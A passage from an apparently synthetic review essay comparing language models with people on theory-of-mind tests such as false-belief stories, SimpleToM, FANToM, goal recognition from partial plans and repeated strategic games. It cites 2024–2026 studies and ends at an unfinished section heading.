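A different way of using the same kind of information helped much more. Shi and colleagues built a system called LIMP, in which Gemini 1.5 Pro extracts the actions from the video and GPT-4o fills in missing objects from the text. The system then applies Bayes' rule to each hypothesis H about a character's beliefs and aims:

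P(H | events) ∝ P(H) × ∏ₜ P(aₜ | H, earlier events) × P(uₜ | H, earlier events)

Here aₜ is what the character does at step t, uₜ is what the character says, and ∏ₜ means multiplying over all the steps. GPT-4o estimates each probability. Suppose a woman has just put a potato in the fridge, and tells a man who is looking for one that she found it there. If she wanted to hinder him, she would probably not tell him the truth, so GPT-4o gives the remark a probability of 0.01 under that hypothesis. The hypothesis that she is hindering him therefore becomes much less probable.

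LIMP scored 76.6%, but only 55.3% without the Bayesian step. It beat GPT-4o by over 23 points, even though GPT-4o was given the correct actions and LIMP's own list of actions contained errors. Shi and colleagues suggest that a language model can more easily produce the lie a hostile character would tell than recognise a lie it reads. The models that misread exaggerated prices had a similar weakness, since they had learned what a kettle costs but didn't apply that information.

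### Results from 2026

In *Who Knows What—and What Does It Support?*, Liao, Shen and colleagues (2026) reported in October 2026 that the gap between models and people on this test was 30 points for GPT-4o but only about 8 for GPT-5.4. GPT-4o scored 63.6% and GPT-5.4 scored 85.5%. The GPT-4o score is 13 points higher than Shi and colleagues had found, so the two set-ups must differ somehow, and comparing models within the later paper is safer than comparing scores across the two.

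Liao and colleagues also built a system that sorts a written log of events by which characters could know about each event and what it can be evidence for. GPT-5.4 scored 94.6% with this system, slightly above the human average, and even GPT-4o scored 92.6%. An earlier system using GPT-4o and the same log scored 81.4%, so the log alone doesn't explain the improvement. However, the sorting rules were written for these kinds of questions and may not work for others.

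In one of their examples, Mary tells Michael that the carrot is in the fridge, although what she has seen indicates that it isn't. A model that takes her remark as a fact about the fridge will conclude that she is being helpful. To use the cue, it has to treat the remark as something Mary did and infer why she did it. When the researchers switched off the part of the system that matches evidence to the question, GPT-4o's accuracy on helping and hindering fell from 84.3% to 67.7%, given the same log.

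Progress has been much less even on MMToM-QA, an older test in which one person searches a home for an object. GPT-5.4 answered 98% of the questions about what the person believes, which matches people. It scored 49.7% on questions about what the person is looking for, compared with 50% for guessing and 88.5% for people. Liao and colleagues' system raised the score on these questions to 91.3%. GPT-5.4 could evidently follow what the person had seen but had trouble inferring their goal from the search, which matters most for judging intentions.

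For simpler scenes, the difference between how models handle pictures and text may be disappearing. A study in the *Proceedings of the 2nd Workshop on Advancing Artificial Intelligence* (2026) asked models where a character believes an object is. GPT-5 was almost always right and showed the same pattern with images as with text, while GPT-4o answered inconsistently when given images.

Almost none of this concerns the voice. The Johns Hopkins clips are silent, *VAGUE* uses still pictures, and *MuMA-ToM* presents conversations as subtitles, so tone and timing are missing for people and models alike. *MSIU-Bench* (Du, He and colleagues, 2026) comes closer, using recordings of real conversations, with sound for the models set up to accept it. It tests whether models can tell who is speaking, to whom and about whom, often from the viewpoint of someone wearing a camera. These questions come before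 any judgement of intention. If a guest remarks on the heat to her husband and the host thinks the remark was meant for him, he may mistake it for a request to open a window.

Google's Gemini 4 Argon did best of the 21 models in November 2026, with 66.4% on the main tasks. It correctly identified whom a pronoun referred to 81% of the time. But it identified the change only 25% of the time when a speaker turned from someone else to the camera wearer, and 14% of the time when a speaker turned away from the wearer. It also wrongly included the wearer in 101 of 150 cases where the wearer had no part in the conversation. The main results compare models only with one another, so they can't show how far Gemini is behind people.

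Training on similar examples helped smaller models considerably. D-ORCA-8B, an open model, rose from 37.6% to 63.0% on the main tasks and from 25% to 63% on noticing when the wearer joins or leaves a conversation, but it improved by only about 6 points at matching a remark to the person who made it. The recordings were of the same kind before and after training, so the cues had been available and the model had not been using them. Some of the gain may instead come from learning which answers are most common.

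## Keeping track of what each person knows, and predicting what they will do

People usually know what happened while they were in a room, but not what happened after they left. Psychologists have used a story from the early 1980s to test whether readers keep track of this. Maxi and his mother put some chocolate in a blue cupboard. While Maxi is at the playground, his mother eats a piece and puts the rest in a green cupboard. The test question is where Maxi will look for the chocolate when he comes home.

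This is a false-belief test. A character in the story misses a change, and the test shows whether the reader predicts the character's behaviour from that character's outdated belief. The right answer is the blue cupboard. In *Traces of Social Competence in Large Language Models*, Kouwenhoven, van der Meer and van Duijn (2026) report that in the original experiment no child aged three to four gave this answer, while 57% of those aged four to six and 86% of those aged six to nine did.

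Predicting that Maxi will look in the blue cupboard takes three inferences. He was away, so he didn't see the chocolate being moved. He therefore still believes it is in the blue cupboard. He wants the chocolate, so he will go where he believes it is. The story states only that he left and came back. A reader who misses either of the first two steps will answer with the green cupboard, where the chocolate really is.

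All the models that Strachan and colleagues tested on the standard version in 2023, including GPT-3.5, scored at or near 100%. So did people, though five of the 51 who read newly written stories each made one error, typically by giving too vague a location. But the story is famous, so a model could pass by recognising it. Researchers therefore change one detail at a time and check whether the model's answer changes as it should.

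### Stating what a character does not know

The simplest change is to state an inference that the story leaves to the reader. *PICTURE* (Jeon and Lee, 2026) marked every event that a character had missed in a set of false-belief stories. For example, it replaced the statement that Owen moved a radish to a bottle with the statement that Liam does not know that Owen moved it. Two Llama 2 models, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o all did substantially better on the false-belief questions, and no worse on questions about characters who had seen everything.

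The models could often work out the missing sentence themselves when prompted to, so this result may be weaker support than it looks for the claim that models need more spelled out. A prompt called PICTURE asks a model to infer what the character knows and doesn't know, then think step by step, without adding anything to the story. On false-belief questions from the BigToM collection, GPT-3.5 scored 41% with a plain question, 56% when told only to think step by step, and 86% with PICTURE. GPT-4o's score rose from 88.6% to 96.5%.

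An older technique has the model delete the events that the character missed and answer from what remains. It raised GPT-3.5's score on BigToM to 70%, but a model that deletes the wrong event cannot recover it. Jeon and Lee's method keeps the whole story available to the model. They did not test people or any model newer than GPT-4o, so their results show that stating a character's ignorance helped older models, but not whether current models still need it.

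Conversations are harder than the stories about chocolate because several people come and go while the subject changes. In FANToM, a test from 2023, models answer questions about what a participant who left and came back believes, who could answer a given question and who knows a given fact. Under the strictest scoring, a model gets credit for a set of questions only if it answers all of them correctly. On the original test, graduate students scored 87.5% and the best model in 2023, GPT-4, scored 12.3%. In a June 2026 rerun on a sample of 174 sets, GPT-5.5 scored 67.4%, and Claude Opus 4.8, Gemini 3.1 Pro and DeepSeek V4 Pro all scored above 60%.

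The newer models sometimes credited people with too much knowledge and sometimes with too little. In one conversation, Josue describes volunteering in a village in Ecuador, and Claude Opus 4.8 assumed that Nathaniel knew about it, although he joined the conversation later. In another, GPT-5.5 didn't credit a participant with a belief that followed from a remark he had heard, apparently because he never confirmed it. We would expect the second mistake from a reader who needs explicit detail. Models also did much better when choosing between two stated beliefs than when listing everyone who knew something, whereas people scored about the same on both tasks.

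The size of the remaining gap is uncertain, partly because a language model marked the answers in the rerun, while the original test used simpler rules. At least one answer in the key is also debatable. In that story, Collin explains a family tradition to Elena. She leaves, Nina comes in, and Collin greets Nina as Elena. The model being tested said Collin believes Nina knows the tradition. The key counts this as wrong, but it is a sensible answer if Collin has confused the two women.

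### How the word "thinks" changes the answer

The wording of a question can also draw attention to beliefs. "Maxi thinks the chocolate is in the..." mentions his belief, while "Maxi goes to get the chocolate from the..." leaves the reader to realise that his belief matters. Two studies from early 2026 measured the effect of this difference with the same 192 passages, made from twelve stories in sixteen versions each. The character either sees an object move or misses it, and the last sentence either mentions a belief or describes an action. The versions also vary which location the passage mentions first and last, so that a model can't succeed by always picking the most recent one. The researchers compared the probabilities each model assigned to the two locations as endings for the last sentence.

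In *Language Statistics and False Belief Reasoning*, Trott, Taylor and colleagues (2026) tested 41 open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. Only 14 of them responded reliably to whether the character had seen the move. The models averaged 56.4% accuracy, where guessing would give 50%, and the best reached 74.5%. In an earlier study, 613 people each read one of the passages and finished its last sentence, and they averaged 82.7%. Accuracy rose by about 8 percentage points for every tenfold increase in a model's size. All the models were small by current standards, so the results are weak evidence about the best commercial ones.

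Kouwenhoven and colleagues tested 17 open-weight models and found that the word "thinks" helped when the character had missed the move but hurt when the character had seen it. The table shows the percentage of correct answers from three sizes of OLMo 2, an open model, before post-training. Sizes are in billions of parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a model.

| OLMo 2 size | Missed the move, "goes to get" | Missed the move, "thinks" | Saw the move, "goes to get" | Saw the move, "thinks" |
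|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 billion | 4 | 56 | 100 | 69 |
| 13 billion | 54 | 94 | 90 | 19 |
| 32 billion | 83 | 98 | 75 | 35 |

The last two columns make it doubtful that the models can track beliefs once the text mentions them, though the first two alone suggest they can. With "thinks", the 13-billion-parameter model chose the object's old location in 94% of the stories where the character had missed the move, but also in 81% of those where the character had watched it. With "goes to get", the figures were 54% and 10%. Using "thinks" raised the model's score on false beliefs but made its answers depend less on what the character had seen.

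Readers have a sensible reason to respond to the word "thinks". If Maxi had watched his mother move the chocolate, a speaker would normally say that he knows where it is, so "thinks" suggests that he is wrong. Trott and colleagues found that people show this bias too, to a degree within the range they found in models, but that people were more sensitive than any model to what the character had seen. They argue that patterns in language could in principle explain the bias but not the sensitivity.

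Kouwenhoven and colleagues also changed the internal activity of the 7-billion-parameter model that had been trained to follow instructions. They subtracted its activity on "goes to get" passages from its activity on matching "thinks" passages, then added the difference while the model read other "goes to get" passages. Accuracy rose when the character had missed the move and fell when the character had seen it, just as if those passages had contained "thinks". Across all 17 models, training to follow instructions somewhat improved how well they handled false beliefs without "thinks", while further training to reason made them worse at it.

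### Transparent containers

In another variation, the character can see what the standard story hides. Anna finds a container of ice cream labeled "jam", reads the label and is delighted. If the container is opaque, she presumably loves jam, but if it is transparent, she can see the ice cream and presumably loves that instead. Tomer Ullman, a psychologist, introduced this variation in 2023 and found that GPT-3.5 still answered "jam" when the container was transparent.

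Pi, Vadaparty and Bergen (2024), in *Dissecting the Ullman Variations with a SCALPEL*, tried to find the inference that models were missing by stating possible inferences one at a time. The June 2023 version of GPT-4 chose correctly 20% of the time, compared with the 50% expected from guessing. Adding that anyone can see inside the container made no difference. Adding that Anna looks at the container after reading the label raised the score to 40%, and adding that she also recognises what is inside raised it to 90%.

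Pi and colleagues checked whether the extra words helped just by moving the label further from the question or by mentioning Anna's mind. GPT-4 scored 27% when Anna recognised what the label said and 56% when she visualised what was inside, so most of the improvement came from saying that she recognised the contents. Comparing increasingly explicit versions of the same story is close to the test needed to show whether models need more detail than people. But the last version almost states what Anna believes, and Pi and colleagues gave none of the versions to people.

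People may need help with these stories too. Strachan and colleagues gave altered false-belief stories to 757 people, who also failed half of them. Pi and colleagues note that people did relatively poorly on the story about a transparent container with the wrong label. Readers may expect the familiar story and ignore the change, or they may not consider what someone can see through the container. A model that fails such a story therefore hasn't necessarily done worse than a person would.

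People also had difficulty with a story in a study in the *Proceedings of the 2nd Workshop on Advancing Artificial Intelligence*. Alice puts her violin in a blue container and goes out. Her sister then moves it to a red one and rearranges all four containers in the room. GPT-5 predicted that 80% to 85% of people would say Alice would look in the blue container, but only 59% to 71% did. GPT-5's written reasoning often cited research in which 80% to 90% of people chose the original container, but those studies usually had two containers rather than four.

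Newer models pass most alterations but still struggle with some. *Reasoning Promotes Robustness in Theory of Mind Tasks* (de Haan, van der Putten and van Duijn, 2026) tested GPT-5, Claude, DeepSeek R1 and Grok 3 mini on new stories written on the same principles, two for each alteration. When someone moved an object between transparent containers, GPT-5 got half marks and the others got none. All four scored zero when the object sat in plain view on top of something. In one of these stories, Adu leaves a flower on a chest, and Lin moves it onto a suitcase while Adu is at school. Claude called this a classic false-belief task and answered that Adu would look on the chest, but the researchers expected him to see the flower as soon as he came in.

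Claude did better on the other alterations when it reasoned before answering. De Haan and colleagues suggest that the remaining stories require picturing the room. If so, these failures would be connected to the surroundings that a written scene leaves out. They didn't test people on the new stories either, and given the result with 757 people, it would be unwise to assume that everyone would get them right.

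### What Mary knows and what she will do

The question in a false-belief story often prompts the reader to think about beliefs, but in everyday life an observer has to realise unprompted that what a person knows matters. *SimpleToM* (Gu, Tafjord and colleagues, 2024) tested this with 1,147 two-sentence stories. In one, a can of Pringles has mouldy crisps in it, and Mary picks it up in the supermarket and walks to the cashier. The first question is whether Mary is likely to know about the mould. The second is whether she will pay for the crisps or report the mould. The reader is then told that she paid, and the third question is whether that was reasonable.

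Mary can't see into the can, so she doesn't know what is inside. She will therefore pay, and paying is reasonable. GPT-5 was right 98.5% of the time on questions about what a person knows, 64.4% on what the person will do, and 40.0% on whether the action is reasonable. Guessing would give 50% on each. DeepSeek R1 scored 97.3%, 73.8% and 65.8%, and OpenAI's o1-preview had the best score for predicting behaviour, 84.1%. People answered the three kinds of question more consistently. *DialToM* (2026) describes the same gap between identifying a mental state and predicting behaviour in another test, RecToM.

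The scores on the first question call for some caution, because every story is about someone who is unaware of a problem. The correct answer is therefore always no, and a model that tends to answer no will do well without much inference. That may be why Llama 3.2 with one billion parameters scored 92% on this question while the three-billion version scored 62%. A tendency to give one answer may also explain the low scores on the third question, where the correct answer is always that the behaviour was reasonable. The word "reasonable" is also ambiguous, since buying mouldy crisps turns out badly for Mary even though she had no reason to avoid them.

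Gu and colleagues then showed each of three models its own answer to the first question before asking it the other questions. The table gives the percentage of correct answers.

| | Knows about the problem? | What will she do? | With reminder | Was it reasonable? | With reminder |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 95.6 | 49.5 | 82.8 | 15.3 | 42.2 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 97.8 | 58.2 | 89.5 | 10.0 | 25.8 |
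| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 97.9 | 67.0 | 96.9 | 24.9 | 84.1 |

The reminder contained nothing that the model hadn't already worked out. But it stated Mary's ignorance explicitly, which the story doesn't, and suggested that her ignorance was relevant. A general instruction to consider everyone's mental state had much less effect. It suggests that what Mary knows is relevant, but doesn't say what she knows. With this instruction, GPT-4o's score on the second question went from 49.5% to 47.3%, and Claude's from 67.0% to 68.9%. The models therefore needed the text to state the specific inference, even though they could produce it on request.

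Asking for step-by-step reasoning raised GPT-4o's score only to 62.8% on predicting what a character will do. More reasoning doesn't help if it is based on what the reader knows rather than what the character knows. In one story, a neighbour sees Emily carrying a toolbox with a venomous snake hidden inside. GPT-4o reasoned at length about the danger and predicted that the neighbour would keep away and call animal control, but its reasoning didn't address how the neighbour could know about the snake.

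### Missing ability or unused knowledge

In *Diagnosing the Explicit-to-Applied Theory of Mind Gap in LLMs*, Saxena, Janzen and Maaß (October 2026) give two possible explanations for the gap. A model may lack some of the reasoning that leads from a belief to an action, or it may have the relevant knowledge but fail to use it. They tested how much of the gap several kinds of help would close in three small open models.

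Llama 3.1 8B identified what characters in SimpleToM knew 99.4% of the time but predicted their behaviour correctly only 28.9% of the time. Reminding the model what the character knew raised its accuracy on behaviour to 63.2%. Briefly training it on an answered question before each new one raised that accuracy to 37.1% without the reminder and 69.7% with it. The model's average over all three kinds of question was 51.5%, which would have hidden the gap between identifying knowledge and predicting behaviour.

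That much improvement from a reminder supports the idea that the model had knowledge it wasn't using. But help didn't improve every kind of answer. Showing Llama answered examples raised its score for predicting behaviour to 66.0%, but lowered its score for judging whether the behaviour was reasonable from 26.2% to 14.0%. On DynToM, which follows how people's mental states change across several scenes, examples raised its overall score from 19.7% to only 32.6%. Saxena and colleagues don't choose one explanation for all the results. An improvement doesn't prove that the knowledge was already in the model, since the examples may have taught it something, and a lack of improvement may only mean that they tried the wrong kind of help.

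*Are LLMs Smarter Than Chimpanzees?* (Yang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) compares newer models with people. In one of its 500 stories, Mark throws a stick for his dog in a park. The dog stops among the trees beside a badly injured person, and Mark, waiting for the stick, calls the dog's name. The task is to predict whether he will look for the dog or call the emergency services. The reader knows about the injured person but Mark doesn't, so the correct prediction is that he will look for the dog.

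People chose correctly 92% of the time. Claude Opus 4.5, the best of the models, scored 23 points lower, GPT-5.4 scored 61%, and GPT-4o did no better than guessing. Yang and colleagues think their stories are harder for models than the chocolate story because the question never mentions knowledge and the story describes no earlier situation that Mark could think still holds. Instead, the story includes a fact that he can't know, which a model has to ignore to answer correctly.

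Some models may also have taken "What will Mark do next?" as a question about the plot, since a writer who puts an injured person in the bushes probably means Mark to find them. People read the same text and mostly didn't take the question that way. The gap between models and people could therefore partly reflect how models interpret questions about stories, rather than how they track what each character knows.

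Yang and colleagues also asked people and models whether a character in a story acted on knowledge they couldn't have. These stories were much longer, at about 600 words, and half contained such a mistake. People classified 76% of the stories correctly, Claude Opus 4.5 classified 68%, and the other models about 60% or less. The gap between people and the best model was smaller than on the shorter stories, mainly because people did worse. Claude's score was almost the same on both.

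### The same choice in two settings

If a reader uses one set of rules to predict actions from beliefs and wishes, the predictions should stay the same when only the setting changes. Muchovej, Royka and colleagues (2026), in *GPT-4o Lacks Core Features of Theory of Mind*, tested this with two situations. In the first, Jason stands beside a closed box, and a covered basket is about 50 steps away. Each holds apples, oranges or both. Jason has beliefs about what is in them and may like one fruit or both. In the second, a visitor to a film festival can see a film that starts in 5 minutes or another that starts in 90, and has beliefs and preferences about action and romance.

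The researchers gave GPT-4o every combination of beliefs, preferences and actual contents, 243 in each setting, and asked what the character would do. In both settings, its answers agreed best with a simple model of a person who weighs beliefs, preferences and effort. But the correlation between its predictions about Jason and those about the corresponding filmgoer was only 0.48. The correlation between settings was 0.78 when GPT-4o had to infer what the character believed, and 0.18 when it had to infer what the character liked.

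In a second test, GPT-4o had to infer Jason's preferences and beliefs from his action. If it infers from his walk to the basket that he dislikes oranges and believes the box holds only oranges, it should also predict that someone with that dislike and belief would walk to the basket. It didn't do this reliably in either setting. Its inferences also didn't match the results of applying Bayes' rule to its own predictions. Muchovej and colleagues conclude that GPT-4o could predict behaviour without having one consistent model of how minds cause it.

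The first result is less clear than the second because the two settings may not be as alike as the researchers intended. Walking 50 steps for a preferred fruit takes very little effort, while waiting an extra 85 minutes for a film may take up a whole evening, so a person could sensibly choose differently in the two cases. Muchovej and colleagues deliberately compared GPT-4o with itself rather than with people, so their study does not measure how consistent people would be. They tested only this one model, in November 2024, and newer models have since replaced it.

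### Beliefs about beliefs

GPT-4 nonetheless matched adults on a task that sounds much harder. "I think that you believe that she knows" contains three mental states, one inside another, so psychologists call it third-order. In *LLMs achieve adult human performance on higher-order theory of mind tasks*, Street, Siy and colleagues (2026) tested statements from the second to the sixth order. They wrote seven stories of about 200 words, each with three to five characters, and asked whether statements about the stories were true or false.

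GPT-4 got 89% of the statements about mental states right and people got 90%, a difference that could easily be chance. On sixth-order statements GPT-4 scored 93% and people 82%, but that difference wasn't statistically reliable either. People were reliably better on fifth-order statements, scoring 98% to GPT-4's 82%. Google's Flan-PaLM scored 84% overall, while GPT-3.5 did no better than guessing. Street and colleagues ran these models between February 2023 and January 2024, so models could already handle such statements before most of the failures described above.

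The human figure is also hard to match. More than 29,000 people each judged a single statement, and the researchers counted the majority's answer as the human answer, so GPT-4 was compared with a crowd rather than a typical adult. Newer models do well in a similar format. De Haan and colleagues gave several of them true-or-false questions about nested beliefs, and Claude answered every question correctly when it reasoned first.

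But each statement in the task identifies the characters, whose belief is about whose, and what that belief is, so the reader only has to check it against the story. A reader of the crisps story has to notice that somebody's knowledge matters, choose whose knowledge to consider, and predict what someone will do. People find it hard to hold many nested beliefs in mind at once, whereas a model can go back to the text. The question about Mary at the checkout involves only one belief, but neither the story nor the two possible answers mention it.

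## How accuracy changes as more evidence about a person is added

A single action rarely shows what somebody wants. A woman who fills a kettle may want tea, coffee or a hot-water bottle, and an onlooker who keeps watching will usually find out which. If models need more contextual detail than people, they should need to be shown more of her behaviour before they identify her goal correctly. Researchers can test this by revealing someone's behaviour a little at a time and measuring how quickly accuracy rises for models and for people.

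### Guessing a goal from part of a plan

In *Zero-Shot Goal Recognition with Large Language Models*, Gusmão, Oren and colleagues ran an experiment of this kind in May 2026. Each problem gives a model a list of goals an agent might have and some of the actions the agent took. The problems are planning puzzles, such as stacking lettered blocks or delivering packages by truck. The simplest type has two possible goals, and the block puzzles have about twenty. The model assigns each goal a probability and names the most likely one, or several if they tie. The researchers showed it about 10%, 30%, 50%, 70% or all of the actions, picking them at random but keeping them in order.

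They compared the models with a conventional program that counts landmarks. A landmark is an action that anyone pursuing a goal must take at some point, whichever way they go about it. A goal's score is the share of its landmarks that the observer has already seen:

score(goal) = landmarks seen so far / all landmarks for that goal

Suppose making tea has four landmarks (filling the kettle, boiling the water, putting a teabag in a cup and pouring) and making coffee has five (the same first two, then grinding beans, putting the grounds in a pot and pouring). After the woman has filled the kettle and boiled the water, tea scores 2/4, or 0.5, and coffee scores 2/5, or 0.4. When she grinds some beans, coffee rises to 0.6 and overtakes tea. Tea was ahead at first only because its list is shorter, so the score is a rough guide when the observer has seen little.

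The table shows the percentage of problems in which the true goal was among those named. GPT-OSS is a small open model from OpenAI, with 20 billion parameters. The last column gives the average number of goals GPT-5.4 named.

| Actions seen | Landmark method | GPT-OSS | GPT-5.4 | GPT-4o | Goals named by GPT-5.4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 45 | 67 | 47 | 44 | 4.6 |
| 30% | 59 | 69 | 37 | 32 | 2.0 |
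| 50% | 69 | 77 | 45 | 36 | 1.7 |
| 70% | 87 | 86 | 55 | 38 | 1.4 |
| 100% | 99 | 97 | 79 | 45 | 1.3 |

GPT-OSS and the landmark method became steadily more accurate as more actions were added. GPT-4o was no more accurate with all the actions than with a tenth of them, and was less accurate in between. A fourth model, Qwen 3.5 with 9 billion parameters, often returned no usable answer.

The scores in the top row are higher than they should be, because a model can raise its score by naming several goals at once. On the block puzzles, GPT-OSS named 6.6 goals on average after seeing 10% of the actions. Picking that many at random from the twenty possible goals would include the right one about a third of the time. GPT-OSS included it 63% of the time, which is better than chance but much less impressive than naming only the right goal that often.

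Under a fairer measure, a model that names four goals, including the right one, gets a quarter of a point. The landmark method then scores 39% at 10% of the actions, compared with 28% for GPT-OSS. GPT-5.4's score no longer dips between the first two rows but rises from 15% to 22%, and it reaches 66% when the model is given all the actions. So GPT-5.4 was using the extra actions, but it shortened its list of goals faster than it got better at identifying the right one.

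Gusmão and colleagues conclude that GPT-4o relied on its prior knowledge of such puzzles and hardly used the actions. In one explanation, it named a relevant block and then gave scores that did not reflect it. It also tended to favour the first goal listed.

The models also differed in how much text they generated, which may matter as much. GPT-OSS produced between 7,000 and 11,000 tokens (words or pieces of words) per problem, compared with about 1,200 for GPT-5.4 and 900 for GPT-4o. The prompt asked for the scores before the explanation, so a model that didn't reason beforehand had to give its scores without working anything out first. Gusmão and colleagues chose this order deliberately, and they leave open whether GPT-4o would improve if it could reason first.

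The prompt also did not mention that actions might be missing. A model that sees somebody put down a block she never picked up may treat the record as faulty. GPT-OSS did this in one problem and gave every goal the same score. This error disappears when the model sees every action, which may partly explain why GPT-5.4 improved so much in the last row.

Sobotka, Karabag and Topcu (2026) studied Llama 3.1, Qwen3 and gpt-oss in games where players can't see everything. They found that the models' internal activity represented the hidden state of the game considerably more accurately than the models' own statements did. These internal representations were fragile, though, and became less accurate when working out the state took several steps.

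The experiment by Gusmão and colleagues shows that models differ greatly in how much they gain from the same extra evidence, and that a newer model can gain less than a small one that reasons for longer. The experiment included no people, so it can't show whether 47% is a poor score after seeing a tenth of a plan. The landmark method can't serve as a human baseline because it works out in advance what every goal requires.

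### Predicting another player over many rounds

The comparison with people comes from repeated games such as the Social Prediction Game, in which an observer watches someone play and predicts each choice. Brown University's *Study reveals how humans learn hidden motives to achieve accurate social prediction* describes the original version. Each round shows a grid of four possible outcomes and what each of the two players would earn from them. The payoffs for two of the outcomes stay the same across rounds, while the other payoffs change. In some rounds the players gain by cooperating, and in others each is tempted to exploit the other.

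Predicting that a player will repeat their last move is a poor strategy. A greedy player may cooperate when cooperation has the highest payoff and refuse in the next round when it doesn't, while a player who dislikes risk avoids whichever option has the worst possible outcome. An observer who has worked out a player's motive can predict that player's choices in a payoff grid new to both of them.

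In *Can Large Language Models Infer Human Actions and Motives?*, Shrestha, Gupta and colleagues (2026) tested several recent open and commercial models on this game. The best came close to people's accuracy but didn't improve over the rounds. In a different game, the inspection game, people recognised a player's motive and applied what they had seen of that player to the new setting, but the models did neither.

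This result is hard to reconcile with the claim that models need more evidence than people. If people improved with experience and the models didn't, but their averages were still close, the models must have done comparatively well in the early rounds, when there was little evidence. Their weakness was in learning from the later rounds, and giving them more rounds to watch wouldn't help with that.

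Sohail, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing mentalization in humans and large language models*, tested models between August and October 2025 and reached a more favourable conclusion about GPT-5. In their version of the inspection game, an employee chooses whether to work or shirk, and an employer chooses whether to inspect. The employee earns more by anticipating the employer. People and models played the employee for 150 rounds against a program that tracked each player's choices and accounted for what the player would expect it to do.

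On a scale from 0 to 1, people earned an average of 0.545 per round and GPT-5 earned 0.533, a difference that could easily be due to chance. GPT-4.1 earned 0.371 because it shirked in 95% of rounds. When Sohail and colleagues asked it to predict the employer's choice before making its own, it earned 0.556. Making the prediction gave GPT-4.1 no new information about the employer, so a lack of evidence can't explain why it scored lower when it wasn't asked to predict.

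The same prompt also raised the earnings of DeepSeek's model and Gemini 2.0 Flash. DeepSeek's predictions of its opponent were no better than chance and Gemini's were worse, so the gains did not come from understanding the opponent. Both models had been choosing rigidly, and groups that switched more often between working and shirking tended to earn more. A program that tracks its opponent can exploit a player that always does the same thing, so the prompt may have helped these two models by making them less predictable.

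Earlier experiments had similar results. In *Playing repeated games with Large Language Models* (2023), GPT-4 took turns with the other player only when it had to predict the other's move before choosing its own, and it started doing so in the sixth round. Quan, Xiong and colleagues (2026), in *Inferring Latent Intentions*, used a word game in which one of six players holds a different word from the others and nobody knows who. Given the same clues, older models such as GPT-4o won as the odd one out in about 10% of games when they decided immediately and in about 14% when they first inferred each player's role.

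Sohail and colleagues also used rock-paper-scissors, with 40 rounds against each of three programs. The simplest program didn't reason about the player, and the most sophisticated reasoned about what the player expected it to do. GPT-5 earned more than people against all three. As the programs became more sophisticated, people did slightly worse, DeepSeek did much worse, and GPT-5 did better.

The researchers then estimated from each player's choices how sophisticated the player believed the opponent to be. By the end of each set of rounds, both GPT-5 and people had identified the right level more often than chance, and GPT-5 was more accurate. The analysis included only players who seemed to reason at the greatest depth. That was 174 of the 188 GPT-5 players but only 80 of the 184 people, so the typical person was probably further behind GPT-5.

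Every prompt included a written record of the last ten rounds, and GPT-5 had no time limit. People had to remember what had happened and choose within three or four seconds. Sohail and colleagues acknowledge that giving both the same history would make the comparison stronger. The record alone doesn't explain GPT-5's success, because DeepSeek had it too, but the experiment can't show that GPT-5 needs as little explicit detail as a person.

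Differences between the games also help explain why the two studies' findings on learning from experience differ. In the Social Prediction Game, the payoffs change and the motive stays the same, so an observer has to find the motive behind choices that look inconsistent. In rock-paper-scissors, the payoffs never change, and a player can do well by finding a pattern in recent moves. Sohail and colleagues also didn't test whether GPT-5 could apply what it had learned about an opponent to a different game, which is where Shrestha and colleagues found the clearest gap between models and people. GPT-5 can evidently adapt to an opponent within one game, but it may do so without forming an idea of what that opponent is like, since winning at rock-paper-scissors doesn't require one.

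### Knowing a character's history

People usually judge someone they know something about, rather than a stranger. Somebody who hears only that Mrs Bennet sent her daughter Jane out on horseback when it looked like rain may think Mrs Bennet careless. But a reader of *Pride and Prejudice* knows that she wants her daughters to marry and that Jane is visiting a rich bachelor's home, where rain would force her to stay the night.

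Zhou, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *The Essence of Contextual Understanding in Theory of Mind*, measured how much this kind of knowledge helps. They turned readers' notes on 20 classic novels into 1,035 questions about what characters believe, intend, feel and want. Eight people who had doctorates or were working towards them answered 150 of the questions in Chinese, choosing from four options. Each question went to one person who had read the book and one who had not. They answered after reading a short passage, then read about 2,000 tokens from the novel and could change their answer. The table gives the percentage of correct answers, including those from o1 and DeepSeek R1, two models that reason before answering.

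| | Short passage | Longer passage |
|---|---|---|
| People who had read the book | 59.3 | 62.0 |
| People who had not | 41.3 | 48.7 |
| GPT-4o | 47.3 | 42.0 |
| o1 | 51.3 | 43.3 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 54.0 | 48.7 |

People who had read the book scored 18 points higher than those who hadn't when given the short passage, and 13 points higher when given the longer one. Zhou and colleagues report a gap of about 21 points, but they seem to be comparing readers who had the longer passage with non-readers who had the short one. Either way, knowing a character's history helped people more than the extra text did. It helped even more on the 104 questions whose answers the passage didn't state. On those, with the short passage, people who had read the book scored 54.8% and the others scored 33.7%.

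People became more accurate with the longer passage, while all three models became less accurate. The drop may be partly chance, since 5 points is only eight questions out of 150. Over the full set of questions in Chinese, GPT-4o's accuracy hardly changed with the length of the passage. People also had an advantage because they were reconsidering an answer they had already given. It is safer to conclude that the extra text didn't help the models than that it made them less accurate.

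When GPT-4o had to write its own answers in English to questions about intentions, longer passages reduced the share containing an inappropriate statement from 70% to 60%. But the answers covered about 35% of the points they should have made, regardless of passage length. The extra text seems to have helped the model avoid some mistakes but not find the right interpretation. GPT-4o also graded the answers, so the exact figures are uncertain.

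The novels were almost certainly in the models' training data, which makes the comparison hard to interpret. In 76 of the 100 cases the researchers examined, DeepSeek R1 began its written reasoning by recalling the character's background or earlier events. That may be why the models beat people who hadn't read the book when the passage was short. But even with some of the history, the models scored below people who had read the book. The models may have recalled the history poorly or failed to connect it to the scene.

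Yang and colleagues object that the questions don't show whether a model struggles with long passages or with what characters think. They point out that models do badly even on the team's own stories, which average 93 words. The answers are also debatable. Two annotators who checked a sample of the readers' notes judged 13% open to interpretation and 7% inappropriate. Even people who knew the books agreed with the answer key only about 60% of the time.

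Yu, Wang and colleagues (2024) argue in *Few-Shot Character Understanding in Movies* that people can grasp a new character from a few observations, mainly by comparing the character with people they already know, real or fictional. A viewer who recognises the type starts with useful expectations and can infer much of the character's history.

### Earlier rounds of a game of deception

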